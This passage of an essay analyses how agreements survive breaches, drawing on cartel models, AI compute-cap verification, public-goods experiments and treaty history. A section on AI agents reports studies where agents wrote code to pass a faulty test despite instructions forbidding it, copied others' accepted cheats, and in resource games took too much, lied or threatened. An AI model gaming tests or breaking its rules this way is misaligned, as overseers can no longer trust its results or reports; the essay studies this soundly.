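Green and Porter's solution is a trigger price. Whenever the price falls below it, all the companies compete normally for a fixed period and then go back to restricting output. Oddly, no company in the model ever cheats, and they all know it. Every price war begins because demand happened to be low. The companies still have to fight it, because if low prices went unpunished, a company would start to overproduce. In one illustration, a war has a 2.5 percent chance of starting in each week that the companies are restricting output, and it lasts ten weeks, so they spend a fifth of their time in price wars. Those figures are close to Porter's estimates for an American railway cartel of the 1880s.

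A breakdown followed by renewed cooperation is therefore poor evidence that an agreement is failing. It may be part of how the agreement works.

The faster the parties detect breaches, the more forgiving they can be. If they punish C for T months and then let it back in, the condition for deterrence becomes L × d^D × (1 − d^T) ≥ g(1 − d^D). With g = 1, L = 3 and d = 0.9 again, the shortest punishments that deter are as follows.

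| Months until detection | Shortest punishment that deters (months) |
|---|---|
| 3 | 2 |
| 6 | 4 |
| 9 | 8 |
| 12 | 18 |
| 13 | 37 |
| 14 or more | None is long enough |

If the five developers can detect a breach within six months, four months of punishment is enough to deter it. With the same rate of false alarms as before, they would then spend about 93 percent of their time cooperating instead of probably losing the agreement. The punishments would have to be somewhat longer than those in the table, because C now risks punishment even if it complies and so has less to lose by cheating. If detection takes a year, the developers can be only slightly lenient and still deter a breach.

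Parties can also reduce the damage from false alarms by choosing carefully what triggers punishment. Suppose that odd electricity readings appear in 5 percent of months when C complies and 10 percent when it cheats, while credible testimony about a secret cluster appears in 0.1 percent of months when C complies and 5 percent when it cheats. Cheating raises the chance of either signal by about five percentage points, so punishing C for either deters it about equally well. But an innocent C would be punished about fifty times as often for the readings as for the testimony. It makes sense to respond to the readings with an inspection and save the serious penalties for the testimony.

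Cartels differ from AI agreements in two ways that affect how a breach should be punished. Green and Porter assume that the companies can't single out a suspect, so everyone suffers in a price war, whereas AI developers with inspectors in each other's data centres could act against C alone. A railway price war also ends and leaves the railways much as they were, while a four-month race to train bigger models may produce the very model that the agreement was supposed to prevent. A forgiving punishment for AI developers therefore needs to be one that the parties can undo, such as suspending chip deliveries or closing C's largest data centre until inspectors have checked it, rather than a short return to racing.

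### How well parties can verify a compute limit

Whether any of these conditions holds in practice depends on how quickly the parties can detect a breach. Koopmanschap and Barten divide detection into monitoring chips in declared data centres, tracking newly made chips and finding hidden ones, which they consider by far the hardest.

For declared data centres, they think continuous access for inspectors, cameras and measurements of power and network use would be enough, because the parties could always shut down a building whose activity they can't verify. New chips are a manageable problem because so few companies can make them. The Dutch company ASML makes all the extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest patterns on advanced chips, and three companies make the high-bandwidth memory that AI chips need. In the worst case, the parties could halt production.

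Data centres are harder to find when their owners try to hide them. The evidence that satellites can spot sites above 10 megawatts comes from a single study, in which a classifier found every large site but missed all four smaller ones. A cluster of 100 H100s fits in a 12-metre shipping container with ordinary air conditioning. If a state actively conceals a site, Koopmanschap and Barten can't rule out a hidden cluster of 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents, though they think hiding one at the top of that range would be difficult. *Could Underwater Data Centers Pose a Risk to AI Treaty Verification?* (2026) examines whether states could put such clusters under the sea, and notes that nobody had seriously investigated how detectable they would be.

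The danger from a hidden cluster depends on the agreement's limit on training compute. If each H100 performs 4 × 10^14 operations a second during training, about 40 percent of its maximum, a cluster of 10,000 could reach the limit of 10^24 operations in Scher and colleagues' draft treaty in under three days. Inspectors could not realistically catch such a run in progress, so they have to find the building beforehand. The 16 chips that the draft leaves unmonitored would need about five years to reach the same limit. Two of the proposals that Koopmanschap and Barten compare set a much looser limit of 10^27 operations, which even 100,000 hidden chips would need more than nine months to reach. A looser limit gives the other parties more time to respond, but it also permits far more powerful models.

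Human sources may be better than satellites at revealing secret data centres, which need technicians, cooling engineers and hardware suppliers. Scher and colleagues propose interviews by inspectors, protection for whistleblowers and sting operations against illegal chip sales. It is hard to estimate how long these measures would take to expose a secret site. A small site employs fewer people, so there are fewer potential witnesses.

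The technology for checking what chips are doing is still under development. *The People Building a Way to Slow Down the AI Race* (Perrigo, 2026) reported in August that a small group of engineers was working on it. *Recent work on AI workload verification* (David (in Somerville), 2026), a survey by a self-described non-expert, concludes that the tools aren't ready. A treaty to pause training today would therefore probably mean shutting down data centres and relying on inspectors and satellites. This would make a pause simpler to check, since a data centre without power can't train anything, but much more expensive, because the same chips serve customers.

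According to War on the Rocks, each improvement in assurance may expose strategically valuable information, while protecting that information leaves doubts that domestic opponents can exploit to demand more inspections. Even so, Shih, Song and colleagues (2026), a group of American, Chinese and other researchers, argue in *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* that verification could widen the range of AI risks on which the two countries can cooperate.

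### Chips that enforce the agreement

A different approach is to build the limits into the chips. In *Part III* of a series on what they call flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, Aarne and Petrie (2025) consider adding a security processor to each AI chip inside a tamper-resistant case. The processor could certify what the chip has been computing, so that other countries can check it. Or it could enforce rules, for example by blocking the training of a model above the limit unless the model has passed certain tests.

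Aarne and Petrie mostly don't favor chips that enforce the rules over chips that only report what they do, because enforcement can put compliant countries at a disadvantage once someone finds a way round it. If chips only report, a country that detects a breach can abandon the limits the same day. But if chips enforce the rules, a country that has secretly learned to unlock its own can race ahead while its rivals' chips are still locked. The rivals may not even be able to change the rules, since one version of the scheme requires every major power to sign each update, and the cheating country can withhold its signature.

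Aarne and Petrie model two countries that each choose between keeping the agreement and breaching it to start a race. Keeping the agreement is worth 1, winning a race is worth W, and both losing and catastrophe are worth nothing. Suppose a race has a chance X of ending in catastrophe and, if it doesn't, the first country to breach has a chance P of winning. Breaching is then worth less than keeping the agreement as long as W × (1 − X) × P is less than 1. If X is 10 percent, P has to be below 74 percent when W is 1.5 and below 56 percent when W is 2. Aarne and Petrie expect reporting chips to keep P close to 50 percent because the response is so quick, whereas rules that bind everyone except the country that breaches would raise it.

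In Gan's main example, each month that a country needs to restart its own programme after a breach shortens the pause by about four months. If unlocking its chips took two months, the pause would be supportable until month 10.9 instead of month 18.9. But this comparison leaves out the main advantage of enforced rules, which is that the cheat has to unlock its own chips first. If this means physically tampering with them one by one, the breach will be slow and inspectors will have more time to notice. A software flaw that unlocks every chip at once would be much worse. Scher and colleagues think that current AI chips probably couldn't withstand an attack by a state.

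Aarne and Petrie also see a danger in chips that only report. If the agreement broke down, every country would already own a large stock of unrestricted chips and could immediately use them for forbidden training, which could start a sudden and very dangerous race. They would favour enforced rules if a few hours of cheating could give a country a decisive advantage, but they don't find this plausible at present.

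False alarms are a further reason to hesitate before leaving the chips unlocked. A quick response helps against a real breach, but if the breach never happened, a country that can restart the same day may begin a race before anyone has checked the evidence. Locked chips would give the parties time to discover the mistake. So the better the monitoring distinguishes breaches from innocent activity, the stronger the case for leaving the chips unlocked.

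## Whether people follow the example of a rule-breaker

Suppose C's oversized training run takes no customers from the other four developers and leaves them with the same reasons to comply as before. D might still relax its own precautions because it has seen C ignore the limit. If people follow bad examples like this, one breach can lead to others even when it changes nobody's incentives. The violations that worried Raz and Smith couldn't spread this way because nobody noticed them.

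In real agreements, a breach usually changes the other parties' incentives and sets an example at the same time, so it is hard to tell which they are reacting to. Economists have a laboratory game that separates the two effects fairly well.

### Public-goods games

In a typical version of the public goods game, four people get 20 tokens each, which they later exchange for money. Each decides privately how many to put into a common pot. Every token in the pot pays 0.4 tokens to each of the four, whether or not they contributed. The group therefore receives 1.6 tokens for each one contributed, but the contributor gets back only 0.4. If all four contribute everything, each ends up with 32 tokens. If one of them keeps everything and the others still contribute everything, that person ends up with 44 and the others with 24.

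A person loses 0.6 tokens for each token she contributes, whatever the other three do. So unlike in the assurance game, where B's racing gave A a new reason to race, her financial incentives don't change when others contribute less. If she then cuts her own contribution, something else must have changed her mind.

In *Are people conditionally cooperative?*, Fischbacher, Gächter and Fehr (2001) asked 44 students at the University of Zurich to fill in a table showing how many tokens they would contribute for each average contribution, from 0 to 20, by the other three members of their group. A die roll then picked one student in each group whose table would count for real money. The students played only once, so none of them could hope to build a reputation or change how the others would play later.

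Of the 44 students, 22 were conditional cooperators, who contribute more when others contribute more. Another 13 were free riders, who contributed nothing, whatever the others gave. Six roughly matched the others up to about 10 tokens and then contributed less the more the others gave, and three fitted none of these patterns. So about half the students would follow an example, whether good or bad, and the free riders wouldn't respond to either.

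Only four students matched the others exactly. Among the conditional cooperators, fewer than 12 percent of the entries were higher than the others' contributions, and most of those who did not match exactly deviated in their own favour. Fischbacher and colleagues call this a self-serving bias and suggest that it could explain why contributions fall in almost every experiment where people play repeatedly.

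### Why contributions fall

Fischbacher and Gächter (2010), in *Social Preferences, Beliefs, and the Dynamics of Free Riding*, tested that explanation. Their 140 participants filled in the same kind of table and also played ten rounds in random groups of four that changed every round. In each round they guessed what the others would contribute. This time 55 percent were conditional cooperators and 23 percent free riders. The average contribution began at about 8 tokens and fell by roughly 0.6 a round.

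Fischbacher and Gächter then used simulations to find out why contributions fell. When they replaced the participants with simulated people who gave exactly what they expected others to give, contributions stayed at about 8 tokens. When they used the participants' own tables, contributions fell much as they had in the laboratory. They also simulated a group with no free riders, in which everyone behaved like the average participant. That participant would give only about 4.4 tokens if the others gave 8. Contributions in this group fell almost as fast, although they levelled off towards the end.

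A group of well-meaning people can lose most of its cooperation without any free riders if each person does slightly less than they see the others doing. A free rider in such a group speeds up a decline that would have happened anyway, so the first party to misbehave isn't necessarily to blame for a collapse.

Suppose five people each contribute 10 tokens, and each always copies the average of what the other four gave in the previous round. If one person contributes nothing for a single round and then goes back to copying, contributions settle at 8 tokens each and stay there. If that person contributes nothing from then on, the other four fall to 7.5, 5.6, 4.2 and 3.2 tokens over the next four rounds. So if developers behaved like this, it would matter a great deal whether C returned to compliance after its training run. Real people would probably react more slowly, because the participants'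 guesses depended more on their earlier expectations than on what they had just seen.

The decline isn't permanent either. Fischbacher and Gächter cite a 1988 experiment by the economist James Andreoni in which cooperation resumed after a restart. It shouldn't have resumed if people had simply learned that free riding pays.

These experiments show that people respond to each other's conduct when their own incentives stay the same. They are weaker evidence that breaches weaken rules, because no rule required anyone to contribute and nobody had promised to. The students may also have disliked being exploited rather than concluded that contributing no longer mattered. The difference affects what the other parties should do after a breach. Penalizing C may satisfy D if D resents keeping to a limit that C has broken, but it might not be enough if D has come to think of the limit as optional.

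### When people can punish free riders

In the basic game, a participant can respond to a free rider only by contributing less, which also hurts those still contributing. In *Cooperation and Punishment in Public Goods Experiments*, Fehr and Gächter (2000) let participants punish individual group members. Their 112 participants played ten rounds without punishment and ten with it, in an order that varied by group. In the rounds with punishment, they saw what each member had contributed and could pay to reduce that member's income for the round. Taking away 10 percent cost the punisher 1 token, and taking all of it cost 30.

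| Average contribution out of 20 tokens | Without punishment | With punishment |
|---|---|---|
| Same group throughout, all rounds | 7.5 | 17.0 |
| Same group throughout, last round | 3.2 | 18.2 |
| New group each round, all rounds | 3.7 | 11.5 |
| New group each round, last round | 1.9 | 12.3 |

In the last round with punishment, 82.5 percent of the people in fixed groups contributed everything they had. In the last round without it, 53 percent of the same people contributed nothing.

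A purely selfish person would never punish in this game, because punishing costs money and brings the punisher little or no later benefit. People punished anyway, even in groups that were about to break up, and they punished most heavily those whose contributions were furthest below the average. In fixed groups, 89 percent of the people punished for contributing less than the full amount gave more in the next round, by 4.6 tokens on average. This willingness to punish makes threats of punishment more believable than they are in the models of rational parties, at least when punishment costs the punisher little and harms only the offender.

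In a longer version of the paper, Fehr and Gächter (1999) mention extra sessions in which people saw each other's individual contributions but couldn't punish free-riders. These people contributed no more than those who saw only the total. For an AI agreement, this suggests that inspectors who can identify C's breach won't keep the others contributing if they can't do anything about it.

People did not form a lasting habit of cooperating. When Fehr and Gächter removed the chance to punish after ten rounds, contributions dropped at once. Groups also earned less with punishment than without it at first, because they spent so much on punishing. Groups with fixed members earned more with punishment from the fourth round on, but groups whose members changed every round did so only in the last two rounds. Some people also punished those who had contributed more than average, and one explanation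 they gave was revenge.

*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) cites a 2008 field study by Keizer, Lindenberg and Steg as evidence that people who see signs of someone else's violation are more likely to break rules themselves. This situation is closer to following a bad example than a public-goods game is, because a passer-by who sees a violation hasn't necessarily lost anything by it. But a passer-by is usually anonymous and answers to nobody for a small offence, so he is a poor stand-in for a developer that has signed a commitment.

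### Groups of AI agents

Researchers have recently run similar experiments on AI agents, language models that act in several steps with little human direction. These experiments are easy to repeat, and the researcher can add an agent that breaks the rules and see what the others do. The results may not apply well to people, let alone companies.

Vaid, at Harvard Business School, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents. Most of the experiments tested whether cheating spreads. The agents worked on programming problems with one faulty test that every correct solution failed. They could submit correct code anyway or report the fault. Their instructions forbade them to write code just to pass the faulty test.

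Seven percent of the agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams that shared a record of past work, 94 percent cheated after seeing a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, compared with 4 percent of those who had seen only honest work. No agent lost anything through a teammate's cheating, so resentment at being exploited can't explain the difference.

However, much of this effect came from the word "accepted", from which the agents learned that nobody was enforcing the rule, besides seeing an example of cheating. When the record also showed that an audit had reversed the acceptance, copying fell from 96 to 68 percent. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, and 34 percent of the agents who saw them still cheated, compared with 7 percent of agents working alone. It is unclear how much of the cheating the rejected examples caused, because 33 percent of agents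 in teams had cheated before they saw any example, after reading that code which passed the tests would be accepted.

The cheats also showed the agents how to pass the test. An agent might have copied a cheat because it worked, without concluding anything about the rule. Vaid accepts that this could be part of the explanation.

The closest case to a single breach was in 12 networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours. One planted agent cheated in every round, and nobody marked any work as accepted or rejected. The share of agents who cheated rose from 11 percent in the first round after the planted cheat to 30 percent three rounds later. It was 44 percent among agents with a cheating neighbour and 2 percent among the rest. When the agents moved on to a second problem, all 3,055 of them followed the rule, so the example spread a particular cheat without making the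 agents break rules in general. But when agents had seen an accepted cheat and went on to a new problem in the same conversation, 70 percent cheated again, compared with 32 percent of agents who hadn't seen one.

The model mattered at least as much as the example. Claude Opus 5.5 saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test in every one. But Vaid also cites a 2026 study by Hu and colleagues in which an earlier model, Claude Opus 4.7, copied cheats far more often than GPT-5.5 did, so the ranking of models may depend on the task.

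*The Subtle Art of Defection* (Kulshreshtha, Du and colleagues, 2025) studied groups of four agents that shared a resource, such as a fishing ground, for up to 12 rounds. One agent in each group had instructions to behave badly in some way, such as by taking too much, lying or making threats.

| Model | Average rounds the resource lasted, all cooperative | With one uncooperative agent |
|---|---|---|
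| GPT-5-mini | 12.0 | 6.0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 12.0 | 5.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 10.0 | 3.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 8.0 | 2.0 |
| Mistral-Large | 6.7 | 4.6 |
| Mistral-7B | 1.0 | 1.0 |

These collapses don't show that the other three agents followed the bad example, because one greedy agent can exhaust a resource by itself. Suppose a stock of 100 fish doubles after each round, up to a maximum of 100. If four agents take 10 each, 60 fish remain and the stock recovers fully. If one takes 25 instead, as in one of the plans Kulshreshtha and colleagues print, the stock recovers only to 90, then 70, then 30, and runs out in the fourth round, although the other three never take more than their share. The experiment doesn't separate this direct harm from any destabilising effect.

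Four of the six models also sometimes exhausted the resource even when every agent was supposed to cooperate, and *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026) notes that most groups failed in earlier work with the same simulation. An agreement among such agents might fail even if none of them breached it.

Seyedin, Yun and colleagues (2026), in *The Politician, the Liar, and the Obedient Worker*, come closer to testing whether others follow a rule-breaker's example. They had groups of five AI agents play a public-goods game for 20 rounds, using models from 2024 and 2025. In groups made up of a single model, with no communication and nobody to punish free riders, Claude always contributed something and Qwen never did. But when one Qwen agent played with four Claude agents and they could talk, agents contributed in 99.5 percent of cases. If Qwen had kept refusing, the figure couldn't have been higher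 than 80 percent, so Qwen must have followed Claude's example and contributed in nearly every round.

Seyedin and colleagues conclude that a group can contain one free rider but not two. In mixed groups without a manager who could punish, Qwen and Grok, both reluctant contributors, drifted towards contributing nothing. But removing the manager lowered cooperation by 9 to 19.5 percentage points in every mixed group that included Qwen, even the one without Grok, so a group can't always contain a single free rider. One agent in a group of five can lower cooperation by up to 20 points by refusing to contribute, so these falls aren't evidence that the more cooperative models followed. The measure is crude, though, because an agent that gave 1 token counted as cooperating just as much as one that gave 20.

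With only two players, one betrayal may be more damaging. *Reputation as a Solution to Cooperation Collapse in LLM-based MASs* (2025) describes experiments by Akata and colleagues in which language models playing repeated games often stopped cooperating permanently after a single betrayal. Such a model follows something like Fudenberg and Koh's pledge, but no one has worked out whether the pledge is a good idea.

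Punishment also helps AI agents cooperate, within limits. Grok contributed in 16 percent of cases without a manager and in every case once a manager could punish it. Qwen contributed more under a manager but kept breaking its promises. The power to punish can also go to agents that misuse it. In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents* (2026), models trained on bad advice and insecure code violated norms and abused the mechanism for enforcing them.

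### From students to companies and states

The experiments used groups of four or five, which is about the right size for an agreement among frontier AI developers, but almost everything else about them is different. The students played anonymously for around $30, made no promises and had nobody to answer to afterwards. A developer like D has lawyers who can tell it that C's breach doesn't cancel its own legal duties, and a board that may ask why it should take a risk merely because C did. Both should make a company slower than a student to copy a rule-breaker.

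Organisations can follow examples in ways that individuals don't. Suppose D's safety team wants six weeks to test a model and its product team wants three. C then releases a model after three weeks of testing, and nothing bad happens. D's incentives may not have changed, but the product team has a new argument, which may persuade someone who was undecided. C's example might therefore change a decision that was already close, much as a small change in one threshold can start or stop a cascade. The same could happen in a government, which has similar factions.

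The self-serving bias probably carries over best to AI companies. Each company knows how careful it has been but has to guess how careful its rivals are, and it has an incentive to guess low. If five companies each try to test about as thoroughly as the others and each falls slightly short, their standards will slip as in Armstrong and colleagues' ratchet, even if they all want to do their fair share. A compute cap is less prone to this drift than an evaluation commitment, because a developer can check whether its own run is under 10^24 operations without comparing itself to others.

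Parties to an AI agreement can also find out why a rival broke the rule, unlike students who saw only a total. *Bad Apples in the Kitchen* (2026) cites 2006 research by Felps and colleagues on how one bad member spreads dysfunction through a human group. The spread depended mainly on whether the others attributed the trouble to a specific source. If A, B, D and E can see that C breached because it was close to bankruptcy, they have less reason to conclude that nobody takes the limit seriously.

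It is harder to say whether the other parties could punish C as readily as Fehr and Gächter's participants punished free riders. A student in the experiment could take away a tenth of someone's income for 1 token and never face him again. A company that stops supplying C loses a customer, and a state that imposes sanctions has to justify the lost sales to its own exporters and may face retaliation. Punishing C would itself be a public good, so if these losses are large enough, each party may free ride by waiting for another to act.

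Objecting in public is much easier. In one of Vaid's experiments, 61 of 80 agents cheated when they saw one cheater and nobody objected. After one honest agent posted a warning that named the faulty test and the rule, 12 cheated, and after two warnings, 2 did. But when the cheat was already recorded as accepted, 82 percent cheated despite a warning. A rival company with billions at stake will be harder to dissuade than a language model. Still, if A, B, D and E want the limit to survive C's run, they should probably object publicly before customers and regulators start treating C's model as an ordinary product.

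## What treaties allow after a breach, and what has happened

If A, B, C, D and E were countries bound by a treaty, the general rules on what the other four could legally do after C's breach would be in Article 60 of the 1969 *Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties*. The convention covers agreements between states, so it doesn't govern a promise made by OpenAI or Google, but companies could write similar rules into their own agreement.

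### Material breach

Article 60 applies only to a "material" breach. A state commits one if it repudiates the treaty in a way the convention doesn't allow, or if it violates a provision essential to the treaty's object or purpose. The definition refers to the importance of the provision, not the size of the violation. A training run at twice the compute cap would surely qualify. A run 1 percent over would violate the same provision, but lawyers disagree about whether trivial violations are material.

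In a treaty between two states, a material breach by one allows the other to end the treaty or suspend all or part of it. With more parties, there are three possible responses:

- The other parties can unanimously suspend or end the treaty, either for everyone or only between themselves and the state in breach.
- A party that the breach has specially affected can suspend the treaty between itself and that state.
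- Any other party can suspend the treaty "with respect to itself" if the treaty is of a kind where one party's material breach "radically changes the position of every party".

The last rule covers promises that a state can't withhold from just one other state. If C breaks a trade treaty, D can raise its tariffs on C's goods and keep them low for everyone else. But if C breaks a disarmament treaty, D can't rearm towards C alone, so it has to either stay disarmed or rearm towards everybody. The convention's drafters had disarmament treaties in mind when they wrote this rule.

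A pause in AI development fits this rule well, at least among the few states that could build frontier models. Each state gives up progress in return for the others doing the same, and a state can't respond to a breach by training a large model only in relation to the state that broke the pause. A compute cap fits if the parties fear that even one dangerous model will be built, but less well if they only want to slow the field down. Evaluation commitments mostly don't fit, because one state's tests are still useful after another state stops testing.

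The rule depends on the character of the treaty, not on who broke it. If a cap qualifies, a breach by E, which has 5 percent of the computing power, gives A the same right to suspend as a breach by A would give E. A may have no strong reason to use that right, but if it already wanted to escape the cap, E's breach gives it a lawful way to do so. To prevent this, negotiators can write narrower terms, because Article 60 does not override a treaty's own provisions on breach.

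They would probably also want a faster procedure. Under Article 65, a state that wants to suspend a treaty has to notify the others and wait at least three months, "except in cases of special urgency". If another party objects, the two sides have to look for a peaceful settlement, and after 12 months without one, either can start conciliation. C needs eight months to train its oversized model, so D could follow the ordinary procedure and still be waiting when C finished.

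Waiting also carries a legal risk. Under Article 45, a state loses the right to invoke a breach if it knows the facts and then behaves as though it accepts that the treaty continues. D might want to keep complying for a few months while it finds out what happened. If so, it should say in writing that it is reserving its rights, because its compliance could otherwise be taken as acceptance.

### Four breaches compared

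States with a legal right to leave a treaty may or may not use it. The following four cases differ in how much the state in breach mattered to the treaty, how visible its conduct was and how the other parties responded.

| Case | Weight of the party | Visibility | Response | What became of the treaty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CFC-11 from eastern China, Montreal Protocol | Largest producer of ozone-depleting substances | Air measurements showed a problem from 2013, made public in 2018 | Publicity, pressure and Chinese inspections, but no formal penalty | Survived, and emissions fell |
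| North Korea, Non-Proliferation Treaty | One small state among about 190 | Disputes with inspectors, then an open withdrawal in 2003 | Negotiations and later UN sanctions | Survived, but North Korea built nuclear weapons |
| Russia's missile, INF Treaty | One of two main parties | Secret tests, with public American accusations from 2014 | Years of complaints, then suspension and withdrawal | Ended in 2019 |
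| Soviet programme, Biological Weapons Convention | A superpower and co-sponsor of the treaty | Suspected from 1980, admitted in 1992 | Accusations, private pressure and visits | Survived without inspections |

Only one of the four treaties ended. In the other three, the breaches did not lead the remaining parties to abandon their own restraint, though some breaches did great damage.

### The CFC-11 emissions

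The first case has the best measurements. CFC-11 is an ozone-destroying gas that factories once used to make insulating foam. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, the last countries still producing it had to stop by 2010. Its concentration in the air should then have fallen faster, but by 2013 it was falling more slowly. *Increase in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China based on atmospheric observations* (Rigby, Park and colleagues, 2019) traced part of the new emissions to eastern China. *Factsheet for two papers that will appear in Nature's 18 February 2021* (2021), from the American government's atmospheric agency, NOAA, summarises the rise and fall in emissions.

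| Period | Global emissions (thousand tonnes a year) | Eastern China (thousand tonnes a year) |
|---|---|---|
| 2008–2012 | 56 ± 10 | 7.2 ± 1.5 |
| 2014–2017 (global figure includes 2018) | 70 ± 10 | 15 ± 4 |
| 2019 | 52 ± 10 | 5 ± 1 |

Scientists calculated the global figures from measurements at 13 remote sites. For eastern China, they measured pollution plumes at two sites in East Asia and used wind data to work out where the gas came from. They couldn't find the source of the remaining rise because much of the world has no suitable stations nearby.

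*China's enforcement of international environmental agreements* (Yang, 2024) describes what happened after the findings became public in May 2018. The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, bought and tested chemicals undercover and reported that Chinese foam makers were using CFC-11 because the legal substitute had become expensive. When the parties met that July, Samoa said that if large producers weren't complying, the small island states' efforts would "be wasted". Japan said it might struggle to keep paying as much into the fund that helps developing countries comply. Nobody in Yang's account threatened to make CFC-11 again, despite these reasons for resentment.

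China denounced the campaign group's report and then inspected 1,172 companies. It found CFC-11 in products from ten of them, and two illegal production sites with a total of 29.9 tonnes. That total is less than half a percent of the estimated yearly increase from eastern China, so either inspectors missed most of the production or much of it had already stopped. China later gave its inspectors portable detectors, set up a hotline with rewards for informers, and raised penalties. The other parties responded formally in *Decision XXX/3*, published by the United Nations Environment Programme. They asked for more research and told all parties to enforce the ban, but did not name any country.

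Some of the decline in CFC-11 emissions from eastern China may have begun before anyone published the findings, so exposure may not explain all of it. Emissions in 2018 were already between the earlier peak and the 2019 level, and NOAA dates the fall in production to 2017–2018. *A decline in emissions of CFC-11 and related chemicals from eastern China* (Park, Prinn and Rigby, 2021) says only that reporting and action by industry and government "perhaps" prevented a substantial delay in the ozone layer's recovery.

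The size of the breach is also in dispute. Old foam and refrigerators still contain CFC-11 and slowly release it. In *Banked CFC-11 contributes to an unforeseen emission rise and sets back progress*, Liu, Duan and colleagues (2025) modelled these releases assuming no illegal production. They estimated emissions of 43,000 tonnes a year for 2014–2018, with an upper bound of 56,000, compared with about 69,000 based on atmospheric measurements. They conclude that earlier work overestimated unreported production. Old foam can hardly be the whole explanation, though. Emissions of two related chemicals, one an ingredient of CFC-11 and the other usually a co-product, rose and fell in eastern China at the same time, as they would if factories had started and then stopped making CFC-11.

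The direct harm seems to have been limited. NOAA expects that, if the decline lasts, the episode will add less than 2.5 percent to the chlorine that long-lived gases put in the atmosphere. Conduct that the treaty permits may do more damage. The Montreal Protocol exempts ozone-depleting chemicals that factories use as ingredients for other products, and Down To Earth's *Repair delayed* (2026) reports a study estimating that leaks from this use could delay the ozone layer's recovery by about seven years. A badly drawn exemption in an AI treaty could likewise do more harm than one party's breach.

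The other parties probably kept complying because they had little reason to copy the Chinese companies. They had closed their CFC-11 plants, their own laws banned production, and substitutes worked. A single illegal foam factory in Shandong didn't make it worthwhile for France to reopen a plant. An AI developer whose rival has secretly trained a much better model would be under far more pressure to do the same.

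### Missiles, nuclear weapons and germs

The INF Treaty of 1987 banned American and Soviet ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres. In 2014 the United States publicly accused Russia of testing a banned cruise missile. Russia denied it, later said the missile's range was 480 kilometres, and accused the United States of violating the treaty too. In December 2018 the United States declared Russia in material breach. It suspended the treaty the following February and left in August 2019. Sixteen days after leaving, it tested a ground-launched missile with a range the treaty had banned.

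Russia's breach may not fully explain the end of the INF Treaty, although the case fits Article 60's simple rule for two parties. The United States stayed for five years after it first publicly accused Russia. It also complained that China, which had never signed, was free to build the missiles that the treaty denied to Americans. China's growing arsenal might have ended the treaty eventually even if Russia had complied. If so, Russia's missile affected when the United States left, and how easily it could justify leaving, more than whether the treaty would last.

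North Korea's conduct did less to weaken other states' restraint. According to Finke, it gave notice of withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 1993, took it back before the notice period ended, and withdrew again in 2003, citing hostile American policy and a resolution by the UN's nuclear inspectors. It tested its first nuclear weapon in 2006. Finke reports that no other state has used the withdrawal clause. South Korea and Japan, which had the most to fear, remained in the treaty, probably in large part because the United States had promised to defend them, which gave them a reason to stay that didn't depend on what North Korea did.

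The Soviet Union helped create the Biological Weapons Convention and then secretly built the largest germ-weapons programme in history, which employed tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax leaked from a military site in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66. When the United States voiced its suspicions in 1980, the Soviet government blamed bad meat. A senior scientist from the programme defected to Britain in 1989 and described it, and in 1992 the Russian president, Boris Yeltsin, admitted it had existed. Russia then agreed to let American and British experts visit some sites, but the visits gradually stopped without establishing what had happened to the programme.

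Most states didn't react by making biological weapons of their own. The United States had given up its programme in 1969, before the convention existed, because it already had nuclear weapons and thought biological ones had little military value. Its restraint did not depend on the Soviet Union's, so in Granovetter's terms its threshold was very high. The convention survived, but it had failed to restrain the Soviet Union, which most needed restraining. If a single secret AI project could cause a catastrophe, an AI agreement might likewise survive until the catastrophe happened.

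### How much four cases can prove

A treaty between two parties can survive a breach, although the four cases seem to suggest that a breach is most dangerous in such a treaty. In 1983 American satellites found a large Soviet radar near Krasnoyarsk that broke the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, another agreement between the two superpowers. The United States complained for years but stayed in the treaty. The Soviet Union admitted the violation in 1989 and agreed to dismantle the radar. The treaty lasted until 2002, when the United States left for other reasons, including its fear of missile attacks by terrorists and smaller states.

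Four cases can't separate the effects of weight, visibility and response, because all three changed at once, along with the technology and the politics. The cases are also famous and therefore unrepresentative, since they leave out breaches that the parties resolved quietly or that nobody has discovered. And each treaty restrained something that states could do without at the time or get in other ways. The United States still had missiles on ships and aircraft when Russia broke the INF Treaty, but there may be no such substitute for the most capable AI model.

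These cases show that a treaty can survive a breach by a major party. They also suggest that the other parties' reasons for complying may matter. In the three treaties that survived, those parties had strong reasons of their own to hold back, although we can only guess how they would have behaved without those reasons.

### Help or enforcement

After a breach, the other parties have to decide whether to help the state comply or punish it. Abram and Antonia Chayes, two American scholars who had both served in government, argued for help in *On Compliance* (1993). They thought that states generally intend to keep the treaties they negotiate and sign. Most violations, in their view, come from vague treaty language, from governments' limited ability to control what happens in their countries, or from the time it takes to change an economy. They argued that sanctions are a heavy burden on the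 states that impose them, and that states rarely use them. They thought it better to make states' conduct visible, settle disputes about what the text means, and give money and expertise to states that need them.

Chayes and Chayes thought a treaty needs an acceptable level of compliance rather than perfect compliance, and that the acceptable level depends on the treaty's purpose. Hume's demand for exact obedience fails for the same reason. In both cases, someone still has to decide what level is acceptable, and for a treaty meant to prevent a single catastrophic model, it may be close to perfect.

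George Downs, David Rocke and Peter Barsoom replied in 1996 in *Is the Good News about Compliance Good News about Cooperation?* They accepted that states mostly comply without much enforcement, but thought this was because most treaties require little of them. They called a treaty deep if it makes states act very differently from how they would have acted without it. The deeper the treaty, the more a state gains by cheating while the others comply, and the greater the punishment needed to deter it. States therefore avoid deep treaties they can't enforce, so the treaties that exist have good compliance records.

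For example, if no country plans a training run above 10^26 operations next year, all of them will comply with a compute cap of 10^27, but their compliance will be no evidence of whether they would keep to a cap of 10^24. Similarly, if an AI company keeps a voluntary promise that requires a week of testing, that is weak evidence that it would keep to a pause that cost it a year of revenue.

A poor compliance record can be just as uninformative. Parties to the Paris Agreement on climate change had to submit new national plans by February 2025, but only 57 of 194 had done so by September, according to Finke. The agreement did not collapse, but a late plan does almost no harm to the states that submitted theirs on time.

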